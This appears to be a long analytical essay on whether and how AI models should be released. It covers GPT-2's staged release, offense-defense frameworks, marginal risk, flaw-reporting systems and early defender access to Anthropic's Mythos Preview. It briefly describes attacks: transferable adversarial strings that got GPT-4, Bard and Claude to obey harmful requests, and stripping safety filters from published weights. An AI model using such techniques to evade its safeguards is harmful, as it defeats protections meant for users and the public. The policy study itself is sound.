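With only GPT-2's paper and its published samples, defenders in 2019 could train detectors and teach people to recognize machine-written text. Solaiman and colleagues described an experiment in which paid online workers did no better than chance at telling human from machine text, while university students who had first gone through several examples as a group did much better. A tool called GLTR, which highlights words to which a language model assigns low probability, raised untrained people's accuracy from 54% to 72%.

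GLTR also shows the limits of preparing for one model. The blogger and researcher Janelle Shane tested the tool on text from other language models, including one trained on *Dungeons & Dragons* character biographies. It rated many of the words as unlikely and misidentified the passages as human writing, according to MIT Technology Review. Defenders who had prepared only for ordinary GPT-2 text could likewise miss text from a retrained version.

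Platforms could look for automated accounts without model weights or samples by checking how quickly an account produced text, how many accounts shared an internet address and who was connected to whom. Solaiman and colleagues expected these signals to remain important, since a good enough generator would eventually produce text that no detector could tell from human writing. Companies already used such signals against spam and fake accounts run by people. A warning could be enough for them if it persuaded them to check for automated accounts before the full model became public.

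The full weights were most useful for finding out what an attacker could do by retraining the model, which OpenAI's partners could already do through early access. OpenAI said it published the last model in November "to facilitate detection of outputs of GPT‑2 models". The release let many more researchers test retrained versions, but it also let attackers retrain the model.

OpenAI's warning to the public to be more skeptical seems to have helped ordinary readers least. Cornell reported its second credibility test eight months after the warning, and no reader in it had mentioned that a machine might have written the text, though some may have suspected it. Publishing the weights sooner would not have changed how they read.

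## Weighing the two effects

Publishing research can help both attackers and defenders, so its effect on security depends on which gains more. Shevlane and Dafoe listed the factors on each side in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* but did not put numbers on them. The formula below, which is not from their paper, only illustrates how the factors combine, and all the numbers in the examples are invented.

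### An illustrative formula

Let c be the share of potential attackers who would have the knowledge even without the publication. Of the rest, a share u could use the publication to do harm. Publication may also lead to defenses that nobody would otherwise have built, and s is the share of harm those defenses remove.

If all attackers do equal harm, the harm without publication is proportional to c. With publication, the share of attackers who have the knowledge grows to c + (1 − c)u, but the new defenses remove a share s of the harm they do. Publication therefore lowers harm when

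(c + (1 − c)u)(1 − s) < c

| Invented case | c | u | s | Harm without publication | Harm with publication | Value of s needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| New text generator | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| The same generator after replications | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.11 |

On this scale, a harm of 1 means that every potential attacker has the knowledge and there are no new defenses. In the software case, 60% of attackers would have found the flaw anyway, and publication raises the share who know about it to 80%. But the patch removes four-fifths of the resulting harm, so publication lowers the harm from 0.6 to 0.16.

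At first, few attackers are able to misuse the new text generator, and publication triples their number. The defenses remove about a quarter of the harm, which is far too little to offset that increase. Once other groups have replicated the model, the same defenses are enough, because publication then adds few attackers.

The third case may be too favorable to publication. Defenders can also study the replicas, so they may learn little from another release. If s is only 0.05, harm rises from 0.80 to about 0.86. So when attackers already have a model, releasing it can do little extra damage, but it doesn't necessarily reduce harm.

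### Timing, unequal attackers and partial disclosure

The formula treats c as fixed, but more attackers acquire the knowledge as time passes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this process mathematically, assuming that an attacker who lacks an AI model has a constant chance per unit of time of building, buying or stealing an equivalent one. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

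Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 per year, which implies an average wait of just over a year. If c rose from zero at that rate, it would reach 0.2 after about three months and 0.8 after about twenty months. With the text generator's values for u and s, publication would stop raising harm when c reached 0.57, after about eleven months. A laboratory could therefore be right to withhold a model at first and release it a year later, even if the model and the available defenses had not changed.

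Withholding a model also delays defenders. Commey's illustrative rate for defenders obtaining an equivalent is lower, 0.70 per year, because small organizations often lack the money and contacts that well-funded attackers have. After a year, about 61% of the sophisticated attackers would have an equivalent model, compared with 50% of the defenders. Releasing the model then would give defenders more new capability than attackers, provided it was equally useful to both. If the model is much more useful for attack, release can help attackers more. In one example, attackers get substitutes four times as fast as defenders but find the model five times as useful, and release still helps attackers slightly more.

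Counting all attackers equally can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the 20% of attackers who could build the text generator themselves cause 80% of the harm. Weighted by harm, c is 0.8 instead of 0.2, and publication looks beneficial. If instead most of the harm comes from petty spammers who could never train a model, c falls below 0.2 and the case for withholding is stronger. Commey treats such opportunists separately because they have almost no other way to get the capability, and a public release gives them nearly all of it.

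A developer can also publish only part of the research. If the text generator's developer releases a paper and sample texts without the weights, perhaps only a tenth of the remaining attackers can use them. If the partial release leads to the same defenses, harm stays at about 0.20. But the defenses may be weaker when few people can experiment with the model.

Another compromise is to share information with selected defenders. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines this option for government information that might help terrorists. For this to work, officials have to know which experts could use the information and what those experts need, but they often know neither. The managers of US-VISIT, an American border program that checks visitors' fingerprints, had not realized that terrorists could evade it by making their prints harder to read, so they would not have thought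 to ask outside researchers about the problem. Outside researchers discovered it from test results on a government website and found a remedy, which was to scan more fingers when the prints were poor.

OpenAI had a similar problem when it chose research partners for GPT-2, because it could invite only people whose work it expected to be useful.

Shapiro and Siegel also found that a government should reveal that a particular site is vulnerable once the chance that terrorists already know passes a threshold. The threshold is lower when disclosure improves the defenses more, which is the same trade-off as between c and s. They also took into account that attackers may respond to better defenses at one site by attacking another, which the formula ignores. Similarly, if a social network learns to block machine-written spam, some spammers will move to a network that has not.

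### Why fields differ

Shevlane and Dafoe compared software flaws with research on pathogens, master-key locks, drones and uranium enrichment. They concluded that publication often favors defenders in software, but that researchers in other fields cannot assume it does. In the formula, the fields differ most in s, because weaknesses in human bodies and doors are harder to fix than weaknesses in software.

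A paper showing how to make a virus spread more easily may prompt work on a vaccine, but developing, testing and distributing one takes far longer than patching a program. Still, Shapiro and Siegel pointed out that publishing the genomes of pathogens could help terrorists but also helps drug companies develop vaccines faster.

A drone that can deliver a parcel can also deliver a bomb, so there is no flaw to remove. Commey describes how cheap drones at first helped Ukraine against a larger opponent. Both sides then adopted them, and cheap attacks began to require expensive countermeasures.

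Publishing a cheaper way to enrich uranium is an extreme case, because it would help a government make material for a bomb and do almost nothing to protect a city. Few groups could use the method, so u would be small. But the formula counts shares of attackers and leaves out how much damage each can do, and here a single additional attacker could cause a catastrophe.

A text generator resembles a drone more than a software flaw, because its harmful and harmless uses depend on the same ability. But it is much less destructive than a nuclear weapon, so the reasons for keeping uranium enrichment methods secret do not automatically apply to it.

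### The master-key dispute

Matt Blaze's attack on master-key locks is an example of a disclosure that people from two fields judged. In a master-key system, each lock opens with its own key and with a master key that opens the others. Blaze developed the attack at AT&T Labs. According to his paper *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), it required an ordinary key, access to its lock, a metal file, fewer than ten blank keys and usually fewer than fifty tries.

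Before publishing, Blaze quietly shared his findings with people in the lock industry, the police and the security field, starting in autumn 2002. A copy of his paper then leaked onto the internet, and in January 2003 AT&T sent an alert to police across the United States. Blaze and AT&T thought that secrecy was no longer possible and that a public warning would do more good than harm. This was close to coordinated disclosure, except that manufacturers could not repair the locks already in people's doors.

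Blaze (2003), in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, recalled that most of the letters from furious locksmiths called him a moron because everybody already knew the method, and irresponsible because it was too dangerous to publish. The two complaints are consistent if "everybody" meant locksmiths, though Blaze thought they canceled each other out. Schwartz (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed*, reported that the head master-key instructor at the lock company Schlage told the *New York Times* he taught the method in his classes, and that a police consultant replied that security managers had never heard of it.

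The disagreement was partly about how many criminals already knew the method. The security specialist Bruce Schneier thought it had long circulated among them. He mentioned a thief who made a master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole jewels worth A$1.5 million (Schneier, *Locks and Full Disclosure*, 2003). Blaze heard from several people who had made master keys to their college dormitories. These stories show that some people had found the method, but not whether most burglars had.

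The method was easy to use once explained. The police consultant gave the instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who made a working master key. If u and c are both 0.9, new defenses need to remove only 9% of the harm for publication to break even. If c is 0.5, meaning that only half of potential attackers already know the method, the figure rises to 47%. Much of the dispute could therefore have come from different guesses about how many burglars already knew the method.

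The locksmiths also doubted that publication would lead to better defenses. In a later online thread, *I was recently reminded of this*, Blaze summarized their argument that repairs would be so troublesome and expensive that everyone was better off keeping quiet. He conceded that this had "kind of worked" for about a century. Owners would have to change most locks one by one, and many might not bother. Schlage's instructor told Schwartz that harder-to-copy keys added only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a door, yet builders were often told to choose something cheaper.

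Blaze and Schneier thought customers would have chosen differently if they had known about the risk. Lock designs that resisted the attack already existed, but few people bought them. Schneier added that some customers might have done without a master key. Some evidence from another industry suggests that publicity can make owners spend money. Shapiro and Siegel found that American power companies became serious about stocking spare parts for vulnerable substations only after many articles drew attention to the danger.

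The underlying disagreement was about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. According to *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)* (Sassaman, 2003), many people in physical security believed that users were not the best judges of the threats they faced. Computer-security researchers thought users should have the facts and choose for themselves. Blaze believed that computer security had originally learned the value of publishing flaws from locksmiths, who later returned to secrecy.

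Neither culture's rule works for every building. Publication gave people planning new buildings a reason to choose better locks, but tenants of old buildings faced more risk until someone replaced their locks. The leak strengthened Blaze's case for publishing, because silence would have left those tenants uninformed while the method spread. If the method hadn't leaked and few burglars had known about it, the locksmiths would have had a better argument for waiting. The argument for waiting is likewise stronger when nobody can yet prevent an AI model's misuse.

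### The conclusion about AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than disclosure does in computer security. They did not conclude that most AI papers do more harm than good. A significant fraction could be well under half, so the comparison with computer security is more informative.

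They also thought researchers should judge a line of research as a whole instead of one paper at a time, because separate advances can combine. GPT-2 wrote fluently but was hard to steer, and models like CTRL added control. Someone who had assessed fluency and control separately could have judged each nearly harmless.

Papers that each spread a capability slightly can also spread it widely in combination. Suppose 20% of potential attackers have some capability, and each of five papers gives it to a tenth of those who still lack it. No paper adds more than eight percentage points, but together they raise the share to about 53%.

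Nobody can reliably predict where a line of research will lead, so judging research by the whole line could be used to condemn almost any useful work on language models. This approach is also fair only if it counts later defenses as well as later attacks. Grover, for example, made fake articles easier to control, but the same project produced a detector for them. A laboratory can withhold only its own paper, so judging the whole line makes most sense for conferences, funders and others who set rules for many researchers.

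### How well the conclusion holds up

Nobody has measured the factors well enough to test the conclusion. Commey listed six unmeasured quantities that a model of release decisions needs. They include how long sophisticated attackers need to get a substitute, how many attackers would act only after a public release, and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

Without measurements, the answer depends heavily on assumptions. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to releasing the weights with few restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of them. That share fell to 7.7% when the inputs varied within narrower ranges and rose to 32.3% with wider ones. These percentages depend on the chosen inputs and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

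Later work has not filled the gap. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, drew on 42 interviews with AI researchers and studied GPT-2's staged release in detail, but Shevlane explained that it did not focus on substantiating the risks. In cybersecurity, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts leaned toward thinking that AI favors attackers in the short term. This polling reflects informed opinion about one field and does not isolate the effect of publishing research.

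Shevlane and Dafoe answer this objection by saying that they offered the conclusion only tentatively. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) agrees that openness favors attackers more in AI than in ordinary software, but it also calls the conclusion tentative because so many factors affect the outcome. The conclusion seems reasonable for text generators, where nobody can issue a patch, but it rests on reasoning about mechanisms rather than on data.

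Another weakness is that Shevlane and Dafoe compared whole fields using a few examples, and other examples from the same fields can support the opposite conclusion. Enrichment makes nuclear research look unsuitable for publication, but Shapiro and Siegel described academic physicists who used published data on radioactive materials to look for better ways to find nuclear weapons in shipping containers. In software, processor flaws such as Spectre took much longer to fix than most bugs. AI research includes both text generators and methods for detecting their output.

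These counterexamples weaken a general rule for a field more than they weaken the paper's main warning. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted AI researchers to stop assuming that the lessons of software disclosure applied to them, learn from several neighboring fields, and then develop policies suited to AI. The variation within nuclear research or software is another reason to examine each kind of research separately.

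*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* has received little direct criticism. A 2020 forum commentary praised the paper but noted that it did not explicitly discuss global catastrophes. The commentator guessed that Shevlane and Dafoe had avoided the subject to make the paper respectable to a wider audience, and thought this was probably wise. The omission matters for the most dangerous research, because even a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh frequent small benefits to defenders.

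A reader of the commentary worried that frameworks for assessing risk would encourage people to tick boxes instead of thinking about a new threat. The commentator replied that this framework was too loose to be a checklist, and that even a checklist would help researchers who would otherwise barely think about risk. Both could be right. The framework gives researchers questions to ask, but someone who already wants to publish can easily guess that attackers have the knowledge and that defenders will find a solution.

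Finally, the conclusion leaves out benefits unrelated to security, and these can change a decision about release. In Commey's calculations, controlled access was best in 31.5% of cases when the benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 6.5% when they were in the highest quarter. How quickly attackers found substitutes mattered less, changing the share from 25.3% to 12.9%.

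## How later arguments about releasing models used GPT-2

After February 2019, people who wrote about releasing AI models mostly cited GPT-2 as an example of staged release and made less use of OpenAI's comparison with vulnerability disclosure. Several borrowed other practices from computer security instead, including threat modeling and central offices that receive reports.

### More choices than releasing or withholding

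In July 2019, when OpenAI had published two of GPT-2's four sizes, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) tried to make the debate over releasing models less polarized in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*. They wrote about machine-made text, images, sound and video, and cited GPT-2 only in passing, as a model whose articles could look convincing at first glance. They argued that a developer makes separate choices about what to release, when, and to whom.

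Ovadya and Whittlestone thought AI researchers might copy other practices besides coordinated disclosure. Biology laboratories assign microbes to safety levels, with stricter procedures for more dangerous ones, and the boards that review research on human subjects ask outside experts to judge each case. Ovadya and Whittlestone acknowledged that they had not checked how well these practices worked in the fields that use them.

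Their list of timing options helps distinguish what OpenAI did from what security researchers do. The last column shows how the terms apply to events in 2019.

| Option | What the developer does | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Timed release | Sets a date in advance so that others can prepare | Coordinated vulnerability disclosure |
| Periodic evaluation | Reviews the risk at set intervals | OpenAI's promise in February to discuss its strategy again in six months |
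| Evented release | Waits for an outside event, such as another group publishing similar work | The largest Grover model, published after others had released large models |
| Staged release | Publishes increasingly powerful versions | GPT-2 from May onward |

Ovadya and Whittlestone also described an "attention hazard", which arises when research or publicity gives attackers an idea they might not have had. OpenAI took this risk when it listed four possible misuses of GPT-2, and the forum discussions of misuse that it later found did seem to follow news coverage. But the same publicity may be needed to persuade a social network or telephone company to build defenses.

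Ovadya and Whittlestone cautioned against treating a lack of misuse as evidence of safety. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in a video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, and misuse could become much more likely if somebody did. They called this process an "access ratchet" because people rarely lose access to a technology once they have it. The same objection applies to OpenAI's November 2019 finding of no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused.

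Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, later moved to Hugging Face and developed the idea of partial release further. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. A developer can keep a system fully closed, release it in stages, let people use it on a website, let programmers connect to it through an API, make it downloadable, or publish everything, including the training data. GPT-2 was the example of staged release, though Solaiman noted that it might now count as downloadable. Staged release is therefore more a way of moving between levels than a separate level.

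A leak can end a staged release early. Stability AI first let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion only on the company's computers and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. OpenAI could spread GPT-2's release over nine months partly because nobody leaked the full model.

Solaiman also found that developers restricted access to language models more often after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters generally stayed fairly open, while large companies tended to close their most powerful ones. These companies may have been following OpenAI's example, but they also had commercial reasons to keep larger models private, since those models cost more to train and were worth more as products.

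### Who should decide

OpenAI itself assessed GPT-2's risks, chose the research partners and set the release schedule. Several later proposals would have given some of these decisions to others.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof argued for common rules in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, published on the website Lawfare in 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe cited the article when they wrote that AI researchers would need a legitimate and effective way to set such norms. A norm can restrain a whole field only if researchers who had no part in one company's decision also accept it.

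The Partnership on AI, which had reviewed Salesforce's CTRL before its release, tried to develop norms of this kind. Salesforce published some of the questions its team had discussed, which came from early drafts of the Partnership's guidance. In 2021 the Partnership recommended that researchers discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, that research leaders consider those harms earlier, and that conferences take them into account in peer review. These recommendations applied to ordinary papers as well as famous models, but conference reviewers usually see a paper after the researchers have finished the work, and often after they have put it online.

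Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who could study a new foundation model before its public release. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, as they did with GPT-2. A developer that chooses the researchers itself can favor friendly ones, who may then worry about losing access if they publish embarrassing results. The board would have addressed this weakness in OpenAI's partnerships, though it could not have fixed any problems the researchers found.

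*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a company's ethics board could set its release strategy. It credits OpenAI with staged release, which it defines as publishing larger models only if no meaningful misuse of smaller ones appears. Such a board could stop a release more easily than an outside body with no authority over the company, but it would be less independent than the board Bommasani and colleagues wanted.

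Bommasani and colleagues also judged that the benefits of releasing models outweighed the harm. They argued that a government or other sophisticated attacker could probably build its own model, so a developer should not give much weight to how such attackers might use a published one. The remaining concern was people who could use a model but not build one, and who might produce spam, fake reviews or abuse. These are the attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. But Bommasani and colleagues also counted benefits that Shevlane and Dafoe had deliberately left out, such as independent audits and better tools for neglected languages.

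Bommasani and colleagues thought researchers needed access because very few teams had the resources to develop foundation models. If so, some capable attackers would have lacked those resources too, and publication would have helped them more than the rest of the argument allowed.

### Whether more capable models favor attackers

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argues that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. It credits Shevlane and Dafoe with the tentative conclusion that publication will probably favor offense "as AI models grow in capability and complexity".

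Shevlane and Dafoe did not make that argument. They based their conclusion mainly on how hard social habits are to change, which does not depend on how capable a model is. For example, the habit of recognizing people by voice is just as hard to give up whether a voice-cloning program is mediocre or excellent.

They did expect more powerful technology to create more opportunities for misuse, and they wanted norms that could adapt to it. They also wrote that disclosure has a larger effect on security, "positive or negative", when a misuse could do more harm. On this view, disclosure matters more for a more capable model, but the model's capability doesn't determine whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more.

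Seger and colleagues gave their own reasons for expecting attackers to gain. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety filters, which in Stable Diffusion meant deleting one line of code, and can retrain the model to do dangerous things. Publishing one model can also help attackers get past the safeguards of others. Researchers had used two open models to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

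GPT-2 is a poor test of this part of the argument because it had no such safeguards to remove. OpenAI withheld the weights to keep people from using the model at all, whereas a company that sells access to a newer model withholds the weights partly to keep its filters in place and watch for misuse.

Seger and colleagues also differed from Shevlane and Dafoe on what needed to be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe worried about weaknesses in society that AI could exploit. Seger and colleagues mentioned those, but most of their examples were flaws in the models, such as bias learned from the training data or a failure to tell malicious instructions from ordinary ones. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had treated weaknesses in society and flaws in models as separate problems.

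Another reason flaws in published models are hard to fix is that some users may not want the fix. People usually want a security update because it protects them, but a safety update to an image generator may stop it from making nude pictures. A user who wants those pictures can keep the old version, because the developer cannot force an update on someone who has downloaded the weights.

More capable models could still favor attackers under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. Publication becomes more dangerous if a model does more of an attacker's work, because people with less skill can misuse it, and if it costs more to train, because fewer attackers could have built it themselves. But a more capable model may also be more useful for defense. Seger and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible, but it needs evidence about both attack and defense.

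They thought a model too dangerous to publish now might become safe to publish once society was better prepared. OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 with the same hope.

### Marginal risk and GPT-2

By 2024, debate had moved to models such as Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) complained that people on both sides often didn't say what they were comparing these models with. For example, a model might give accurate information about a dangerous virus that a web search might also provide. They proposed measuring a release's marginal risk against a stated baseline, such as closed models or older technology.

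Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step framework from threat modeling in computer security. They did not apply it to GPT-2, but the evidence from 2019 is good enough to try. The table applies it to the threat of fake news from the largest model, released that November.

| Step | What the analyst must do | GPT-2 in November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Name the misuse, the attackers and their resources | Programmers who could run the model but not train it use it to write fake news |
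| 2. Describe the existing risk | Estimate the harm without the release | People already wrote fake news by hand, and the 774M model was public |
| 3. Describe existing defenses | Say how people already protect themselves | Platforms looked for automated accounts, whoever wrote the posts |
| 4. Find evidence of marginal risk | Show what the release adds | Readers rated the largest model's stories only slightly more credible than the 774M model's |
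| 5. Judge how easily defenders can respond | Consider new defenses as well as old ones | Detectors caught most ordinary GPT-2 text but did worse on retrained versions |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Say what could make the answer wrong | The main test used one news story, and OpenAI could see little of what governments were doing |

The marginal risk of the November release looks low. The same steps give a less reassuring answer for February, when nobody had published an equivalent model or run the credibility tests. An analyst could have filled in the first three rows but would have had almost no evidence for the fourth. OpenAI obtained some of that evidence by giving researchers access while it withheld the model from the public, so it would have been hard to provide evidence of marginal risk before any delay.

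The estimated harm from publishing a model's weights also depends on what publication is compared with. In an invented example, scammers do 100 units of harm with old tools, 130 with a closed model and 150 with published weights. Publication adds 50 units if scammers would otherwise have only the old tools, but 20 if the closed model is already available. Kapoor and colleagues accepted either comparison as long as the analyst states which one is used. They also warned against assuming that closed models are safe, since users can sometimes get around their safeguards.

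Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to check seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, and found six incomplete. Ovadya and Whittlestone's work on voice cloning, for example, identified the threat clearly but hardly compared open models with closed ones. Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, another of the six, did not identify particular attackers or show that open models had contributed to any incident. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but that it could not show by itself that open models had increased the risk.

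A 2023 study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but Kapoor and colleagues thought that distributing it, including running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, probably cost more than writing it. Their point also applies to GPT-2. If writing accounts for a tenth of a campaign's budget, even free text cuts the total by only 10%.

They found considerable marginal risk in one of their two examples, sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had made these much easier to create, and platforms could do little about copies already in circulation. In the other example, programs that search software for vulnerabilities, they thought open models added little risk because defenders could use the same tools. That judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change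 the balance between attack and defense. These assumptions look less secure now that some developers give such models to selected defenders first.

### Why the two approaches can disagree

Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk approach can lead to a different conclusion about a release than Shevlane and Dafoe's approach. Kapoor and colleagues consider what a model adds to what attackers already have, while Shevlane and Dafoe asked which rule would be best for the whole field. In November 2019, a marginal-risk analysis supported releasing GPT-2 because larger models were already public. Shevlane and Dafoe would also have asked whether the developers of those larger models should have published them.

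The approaches also treat defenses differently. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publication would help defenders protect people. Kapoor and colleagues also counted defenses unrelated to the publication. If an email filter stops a scam regardless of who wrote it, a new text generator adds little risk even if its release teaches defenders nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe could still classify that release as slightly harmful, while Kapoor and colleagues would emphasize that the harm was small.

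Marginal risk is better suited to judging a particular release than to setting rules for a long series of small advances, because it requires the analyst to name a threat and look for evidence. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework also does not weigh risks against benefits, cover dangers nobody has thought of, or require developers to coordinate with the platforms where harm occurs.

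Marginal risk soon became a common term. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, repeats the six steps. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) applies the concept to models for medicine and warns that a developer cannot take back published weights. This matters because a model that adds little risk today may become more dangerous when someone builds a better tool around it.

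OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with open models from other developers. They concluded that it added little to what those models could already do, which contributed to the decision to release it. By trying to produce the dangerous version before anyone else could, OpenAI got evidence about retraining without months of partial release. In 2019 it had instead studied the misuse of smaller models before releasing larger ones.

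Commey's 2026 model of release decisions is closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's approach because it separates opportunists from sophisticated attackers. A single comparison with the best AI model already available could hide the difference between the two groups.

### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive in a sudden leap. That expectation was a reason to treat existing systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as practice, and OpenAI presented its handling of GPT-2 as an example. It now expected progress to be continuous, and thought the best way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from it.

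Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and left OpenAI in 2024, objected on social media that the company was rewriting history. He argued that OpenAI had already followed the approach it now recommended, by releasing GPT-2 in steps and sharing what it learned at each one, and that the decision had not depended on expecting a sudden leap. He accepted that releasing the whole model at once would probably have turned out fine, but did not think this made the caution excessive given what people knew at the time. He also worried that OpenAI was beginning to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down.

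The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage's account of the motive. Someone could worry about the misuses OpenAI named, such as spam and fake news, without a view on how suddenly AI will advance. His description of the process fits the record less well, because OpenAI did not announce staged release until May and seems to have worked out part of the plan along the way.

The dispute matters because the two accounts support different policies. Developers have a reason to release new models sooner if the caution over GPT-2 was exaggerated, but a reason to leave time for research between release steps if GPT-2 was an early case of learning through gradual release. The lack of known misuse is consistent with both accounts.

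### Reporting flaws to developers

Vulnerability disclosure fits AI better when the problem is a flaw in a system its developer still controls. If someone finds a way to make a chatbot reveal private data, the company can change the model or its filters on its own computers, and every user gets the fix at once.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a shared center to pass reports to every affected developer. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues presented a working form based on similar ideas, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts, including staff of AI companies and CERT/CC.

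They found that even experienced AI researchers often did not know where to send a report. Some companies had two or three addresses for different kinds of problems, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Many people posted their methods for getting around a model's safeguards on social media, which is close to full disclosure.

A flaw may also affect several companies' models, like the strings of characters that worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. A researcher who wants to warn everyone has to fill in a different form for each company, because recipients do not normally pass reports on. The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and can send one report to several developers and coordinators. CERT/CC has long done something similar for software flaws that affect many vendors. Such a form might have helped AI developers in 2019, who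 often did not know whom to contact.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly than a software vulnerability, to include any condition that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not there is an attacker. Some of these flaws can't be completely fixed. A company can block one harmful request while a slightly different wording still works, so publishing the details after 90 days may expose a problem that is only partly fixed. Reporting also works less well for downloaded models, because their users can ignore updates.

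### Reporting dangerous capabilities to government

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a system for reporting dangerous capabilities of AI models. A developer or outside researcher who found that a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon would tell a central coordinator connected to the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to agencies and companies that could respond, ideally before the public had access to the model.

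This proposal fits GPT-2 better than flaw reporting does, because the danger comes from the model's users. It also fills a gap in OpenAI's 2019 process, which had no central office to warn the organizations that might have to defend against misuse. The developer can delay the release, restrict access or add safeguards, but it cannot always remove a dangerous ability without also removing a useful one.

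How useful a warning is therefore depends largely on who receives it. Email providers could have acted on a government warning about GPT-2, but newspaper readers could have done little with one. A warning that a new model is good at finding software vulnerabilities is more useful, because vendors can look for the flaws and patch them before attackers get a similar model.

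## Giving defenders early access to models that find software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic gave some organizations that maintain important software access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could patch flaws in their code before attackers had a similar model. Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities in widely used programs and build working exploits for them, and Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public.

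OpenAI's comparison with vulnerability disclosure was weak in 2019 largely because no vendor could fix readers' tendency to trust fluent text. Mythos Preview was dangerous because it could find software flaws, which a vendor can usually patch. Coordinated disclosure therefore applied almost literally to the flaws it found. It applied less well to the model itself, a general-purpose tool like GPT-2, because patching one program does not stop the model from finding flaws in another.

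### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its plan on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers, some of whom might be less careful, to build similar models soon.

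Anthropic also published some evidence of the danger. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was 16 years old and was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had already patched both, so Anthropic could describe them safely.

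Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was probably the larger change, since building them had been slow work for experts. The Decoder reported that the model produced 181 working exploits in a test on the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous leading model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

In independent tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. But the test systems had almost no defenses. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

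### From access to publication

When a partner scans its own code, the finder and the vendor are the same organization, so nobody has to send a report or negotiate a deadline. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the program. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic relaxed this rule in May, letting partners share findings and tools with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Many products share components, so a partner that finds a flaw in one of these components may need to warn people outside the program.

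Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself, and here the steps resemble those of any coordinated disclosure:

1. A Claude model searches the code and lists suspected flaws.
2. A reviewer, usually from one of six outside security firms, reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
3. Anthropic or the firm checks whether a fix already exists and writes a private report to the software's maintainers.
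4. The maintainers write, test and release a patch.
5. Anthropic publishes the details after the patch or the deadline.

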